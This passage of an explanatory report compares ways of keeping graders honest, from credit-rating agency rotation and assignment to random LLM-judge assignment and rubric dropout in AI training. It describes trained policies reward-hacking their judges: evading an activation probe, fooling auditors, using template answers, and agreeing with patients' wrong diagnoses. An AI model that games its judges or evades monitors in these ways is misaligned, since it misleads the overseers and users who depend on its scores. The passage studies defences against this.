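But suppose the auditor's mistakes follow a pattern, and it catches one version of the trick only 20 percent of the time. That version earns 2.9 points on average, so training will make it more common. Wong and colleagues tested this idea by simulating auditors with purely random errors. Simulated auditors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time did at least as well as real ones whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. An auditor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a penalty.

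Larger and more frequent penalties prevented more cheating but also put more pressure on the policy to evade the auditor. Removing answers flagged by the probe from training, instead of penalizing them, stopped the policy from learning to change its internal activity to avoid the probe, but the policy still found tricks that the probe had missed from the start. With LLM judges, removing flagged answers had no clear advantage over penalizing them. More capable judges remained more reliable during training, even though all the judges had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

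Penalizing answers that a judge flags can work if it is done carefully. In a simulated medical chat, the reward partly favored agreeing with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis. The researchers used a more capable judge, set it to flag answers more readily, and included easier questions. The policy then gave in to patients about as rarely as one trained without the faulty reward, and its answers were as accurate as before.

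A developer who uses an auditor this way needs another auditor to check the result, and a second LLM may be too similar to the first. When policies in the programming experiment learned to fool their auditor, three other judges not used in training lost about three quarters as much accuracy as the auditor. A program that restores the original tests and reruns the code would not share that weakness, because it ignores anything the policy writes to explain or justify its answer.

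## Changing graders: rotation and random assignment

A panel has several graders score every answer. It is cheaper to use one grader at a time and keep changing it, so that nobody can prepare for a particular one. The grader can change on a schedule, such as a new rating agency every four years, or a lottery can pick one for each new item. A developer can also keep the same grader and vary its criteria. Lawmakers have proposed schedules and lotteries for credit ratings, and AI researchers have tested varying the criteria.

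### A board to choose the rating agency

In May 2010, during the debate on the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, Senator Al Franken proposed that issuers no longer choose who rates their structured products. The Senate passed his amendment by 64 votes to 35 (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). Representative Brad Sherman, who had offered an earlier version in the House, compared the existing system to a league in which one team picks the umpire (National Mortgage Professional's *Sen. Franken, Rep. Sherman and Ohio AG Codray call for credit rating*).

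The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the amendment. It would have created a Credit Rating Agency Board, most of whose members would have represented investors. Issuers would have had to ask the board for a first rating. The board would then have picked a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or some other method, without considering which agency the issuer preferred. It would have evaluated every agency at least once a year and could have given more work to those that did well. Issuers could still have bought extra ratings afterwards, but they would have had to make clear to the public which agency the board had chosen.

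Suppose three agencies require 10, 12 and 15 percent subordination for a AAA tranche. An arranger that can choose its agency needs only 10 percent. If a lottery picks the agency and the arranger then adjusts the deal to suit it, the average requirement rises to 12.3 percent. If the arranger must finish the deal before the draw, a deal with 10 percent subordination earns AAA only one time in three, and the arranger needs 15 percent to be sure of passing. The amendment did not require the arranger to finish first, so although it would have reduced rating shopping, an arranger with copies of all three models could still have tuned each deal to the agency it drew.

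### A study instead of a lottery

Congress weakened the plan in the final act. Under the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), the SEC had two years to study the idea. It was then to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's version unless it found a better one.

The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study examined three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing program for unsolicited ratings, and other ways of paying the agencies. It recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013.

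The program for unsolicited ratings requires an arranger to share its data with agencies it has not hired, so that they can publish their own ratings. According to the Congressional Record, Franken told the Senate in July 2013 that the program had produced only one or two ratings by the time of the study. At the roundtable, SEC commissioner Troy Paredes had pointed out that publishing a harsh rating may be a poor way to win business from issuers, and a representative of Standard and Poor's had argued that government assignment could create uncertainty and slow down markets. Franken complained that the SEC had still not proposed a meaningful reform three years after the act.

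Shopping for ratings has remained easy, at least in Europe. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises rating agencies in the European Union. Its *Final Report on CLO Methodologies* (2023), which covers CDOs made of company loans, says that the agencies give arrangers tools to simulate the ratings they can expect, and that arrangers can identify which agency may rate each tranche most favorably.

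### Europe's unused rotation rule

The European regulation that made second ratings compulsory in 2013 also introduced rotation, but only for re-securitizations, deals whose pools contain tranches of other deals. An agency may rate new re-securitizations of assets from the same originator for at most four years. It must then wait as long as its contract lasted, up to four years, before it can take on such work for that originator's assets again.

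ESMA's *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015) describes two exemptions from the rotation rule. One covers agencies with fewer than 50 employees working on ratings or less than €10 million in annual revenue from them. The other applies when at least four agencies each rate more than 10 percent of the originator's outstanding re-securitizations.

By 2015 nobody had used the rule, because no registered agency had rated a new re-securitization in the EU since it took effect. The market for them had not recovered from the crisis. ESMA also doubted that rotation could work with so few agencies. Only four had ever rated re-securitizations in the EU, and each deal needed two ratings. If rotation excluded two agencies, the issuer would have to hire the other two. If the issuer had originally hired three, only one would be left, which is fewer than the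 law requires.

The EU has since banned re-securitization, with limited exceptions, and a 2025 European Commission proposal would keep the ban. The rotation rule therefore applies to few deals, and its record up to 2015 cannot show whether rotation makes ratings more accurate.

### Fewer favors, but less reason to be right

The main argument for rotation is that an agency has less reason to please a client it will soon lose. The European Commission cited research showing that, during the crisis, agencies rated large issuers' structured products more favorably than comparable products from smaller issuers. Rotation could also give new agencies a chance to win business, because issuers otherwise tend to stay with an agency, knowing that if they leave, investors may wonder why.

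But a new agency has to learn about the client, which costs money and may lead to mistakes. Its rating may also differ from the old one only because it uses another method. When the Commission considered rotation, European mortgage lenders and issuers of covered bonds (bonds backed by loans that stay on a bank's books) argued that it would make ratings more volatile, raise costs and support agencies with no proven record (GlobalCapital's *Scrap ratings rotation, ECBC tells European Commission*).

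An agency may also take less care if accuracy does not bring it more work. Under rotation, it loses the client after four years however good its ratings are, and a simple lottery gives good and bad agencies the same share of deals. Franken's board could have rewarded accuracy but would have had trouble measuring it. Suppose a careless agency's AAA tranches each have a 1 percent chance of failing within ten years, five times the rate for a careful agency. If the careless agency rates 100 tranches and they fail independently, there is a 37 percent chance that none fail in that time. The board could use downgrades, which come sooner than failures, but a downgrade is partly the agency's own opinion.

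Changing agencies does not help when they all make the same mistake. Howard Simons, a strategist at Bianco Research, objected to Franken's plan because he thought the agencies would always follow the herd (International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*).

### A trick that fools one judge in four

An AI judge has no client to keep, so the case for changing judges depends on how the change affects the policy in training. Suppose a developer has four judges and draws one at random for each group of answers to a problem. A pattern that always fools judge A and never fools the others still earns a reward a quarter of the time.

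Whether the pattern spreads depends on how often ordinary answers pass. Suppose they pass 20 percent of the time with every judge. If the developer used only judge A, answers with the pattern would pass 80 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. If the developer drew judges at random, the gap would depend on how many of them the pattern fools.

| Judges that accept the pattern | How often it passes | Lead over ordinary answers |
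|---|---|---|
| One of four | 25% | 5 points |
| Two of four | 50% | 30 points |
| All four | 100% | 80 points |

Random draws cut the lead of the pattern that fools only judge A to a sixteenth of what it was. Training still favors the pattern, but much more weakly, so the pattern should spread far more slowly. If ordinary answers passed 30 percent of the time, the pattern would pass less often than they do, and training would tend to remove it. A pattern that fools all four judges keeps its whole lead, so random draws push the policy towards whatever flaws the judges share.

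Drawing one judge at random gives the same reward on average as averaging all four judges' scores. It takes about a quarter of the compute, but the reward is noisier. A majority vote would reject the first pattern every time.

The same judge should score all the answers in a group. Otherwise an answer may score higher than the others only because its judge was more lenient, and the policy will learn from that chance difference.

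Replacing judges on a schedule gives less protection against this pattern. If the developer uses judge A alone for the first 75 steps, the pattern keeps its 80-point lead throughout. In the run whose outcome Lyu and colleagues predicted from exposure, the policy began exploiting its judge at step 60. Judge B would stop rewarding the pattern, but only after the policy had learned it. If judge A comes last instead, the finished model may still use the pattern.

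### Leaving out half the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the same judge throughout training but changed which criteria counted. A fixed rubric often contains general criteria such as "well-organized". A policy can meet that criterion on every question by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the content.

At each training step, the researchers left out a random part of each rubric and calculated the reward from the rest:

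reward = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as satisfied and 0 if not. The random part is mₖ, which is 1 if the criterion counts in that step and 0 if it doesn't. At least three criteria count in every step. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, for the same reason that they should be scored by the same judge.

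The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on medical or science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policies on other questions, from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Both the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded their answers. The gold judge cost 20 times as much per word, which made it too expensive to use on every training answer.

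Without dropout, the largest policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The table compares the highest gold score without dropout with the average gold scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions and policy size | Peak, no dropout | Later average, no dropout | Later average, 30% left out | Later average, 50% left out |
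|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks, but it usually made the later decline smaller. With half the criteria left out, the largest policy still lost 16.4 points on science questions after its peak. The benefit lasted when the researchers extended the largest policy's training to two passes through the data.

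In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than both of the later averages with dropout, so a developer who can run regular gold checks would do better to stop training near the peak. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge may also have faults.

The evidence for dropout is stronger in science than in medicine. Most settings had only one training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria left out. The later averages were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the gain in the table could be luck. All six science comparisons favored dropout, and several of the gains were larger.

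The largest policy's biggest gains were on criteria that are hard to satisfy with a template. With half the criteria left out, it satisfied 55.9 percent of the science criteria that required a comparison, compared with 41.9 percent without dropout. The policy without dropout came to rely on repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training all its science answers reached the length limit.

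### Why leaving out criteria slows gaming

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. Both lead by 4 points on the full rubric. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer leads by 4 points half the time and by nothing the other half, while the second leads by 1 to 3 points in 14 cases out of 16.

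The policy therefore gets a noisier signal about a trick that satisfies one criterion than about an answer that is better in several ways. Noise slows learning, but dropout does not change which answer scores higher on the rubric on average. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

The number of criteria that remain also matters. On medical questions, leaving out 60 percent of the criteria lowered the largest policy's later average slightly, from 28.2 without dropout to 27.7. The remaining criteria may have covered too little of what makes an answer good.

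Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. A rubric for a medical question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury had three criteria about the injury becoming rare in older children. If each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5 percent of the time, so the policy nearly always earns something for that point. The researchers therefore also tried leaving out whole groups of similar criteria, which removes the point half the time.

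This version, which groups the criteria, scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and policy size. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, it scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

Giving some criteria more weight did not work as a substitute. Yang and colleagues tested a method that emphasizes the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. In their only run, its later average on medical questions was 27.0, lower than with no intervention. They suspect that the method put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

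### New prompts and new questions

A developer can also vary the judge's prompt, for example by randomly choosing one of several wordings for each group of answers. The presence of this option in a training system doesn't show that it reduces gaming. The dropout experiments don't settle the question either, because they changed which of the judge's verdicts counted, not the wording of its instructions. A direct test would train one policy with a fixed prompt and another with random prompts, then compare their gold scores.

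Changing a judge's prompt would probably stop some tricks but not others. The constant answer that Zheng and colleagues built imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so a different layout might have defeated it. But a flaw in the model itself can survive many wordings of its prompt. Liu and colleagues rewrote their gold judge's instructions to target answers with invented platform rules, and the judge still gave those answers high scores.

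Evaluators can also replace a benchmark's questions, which helps against models that have memorized the answers. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems along with their dates, so a tester can choose ones published after a model's training data ends. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to all 500 questions in a benchmark but would otherwise get only 60 percent right. If evaluators replace 100 questions, its total score falls only to 92 percent. But it scores 100 percent on the old questions and about 60 percent on the new ones, and that gap reveals the memorization, provided that other models' scores don't drop as much on the new questions.

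New questions offer much less protection against a flaw in the judge, which is why the constant answer also worked on questions that Zheng and colleagues had not used to tune it.
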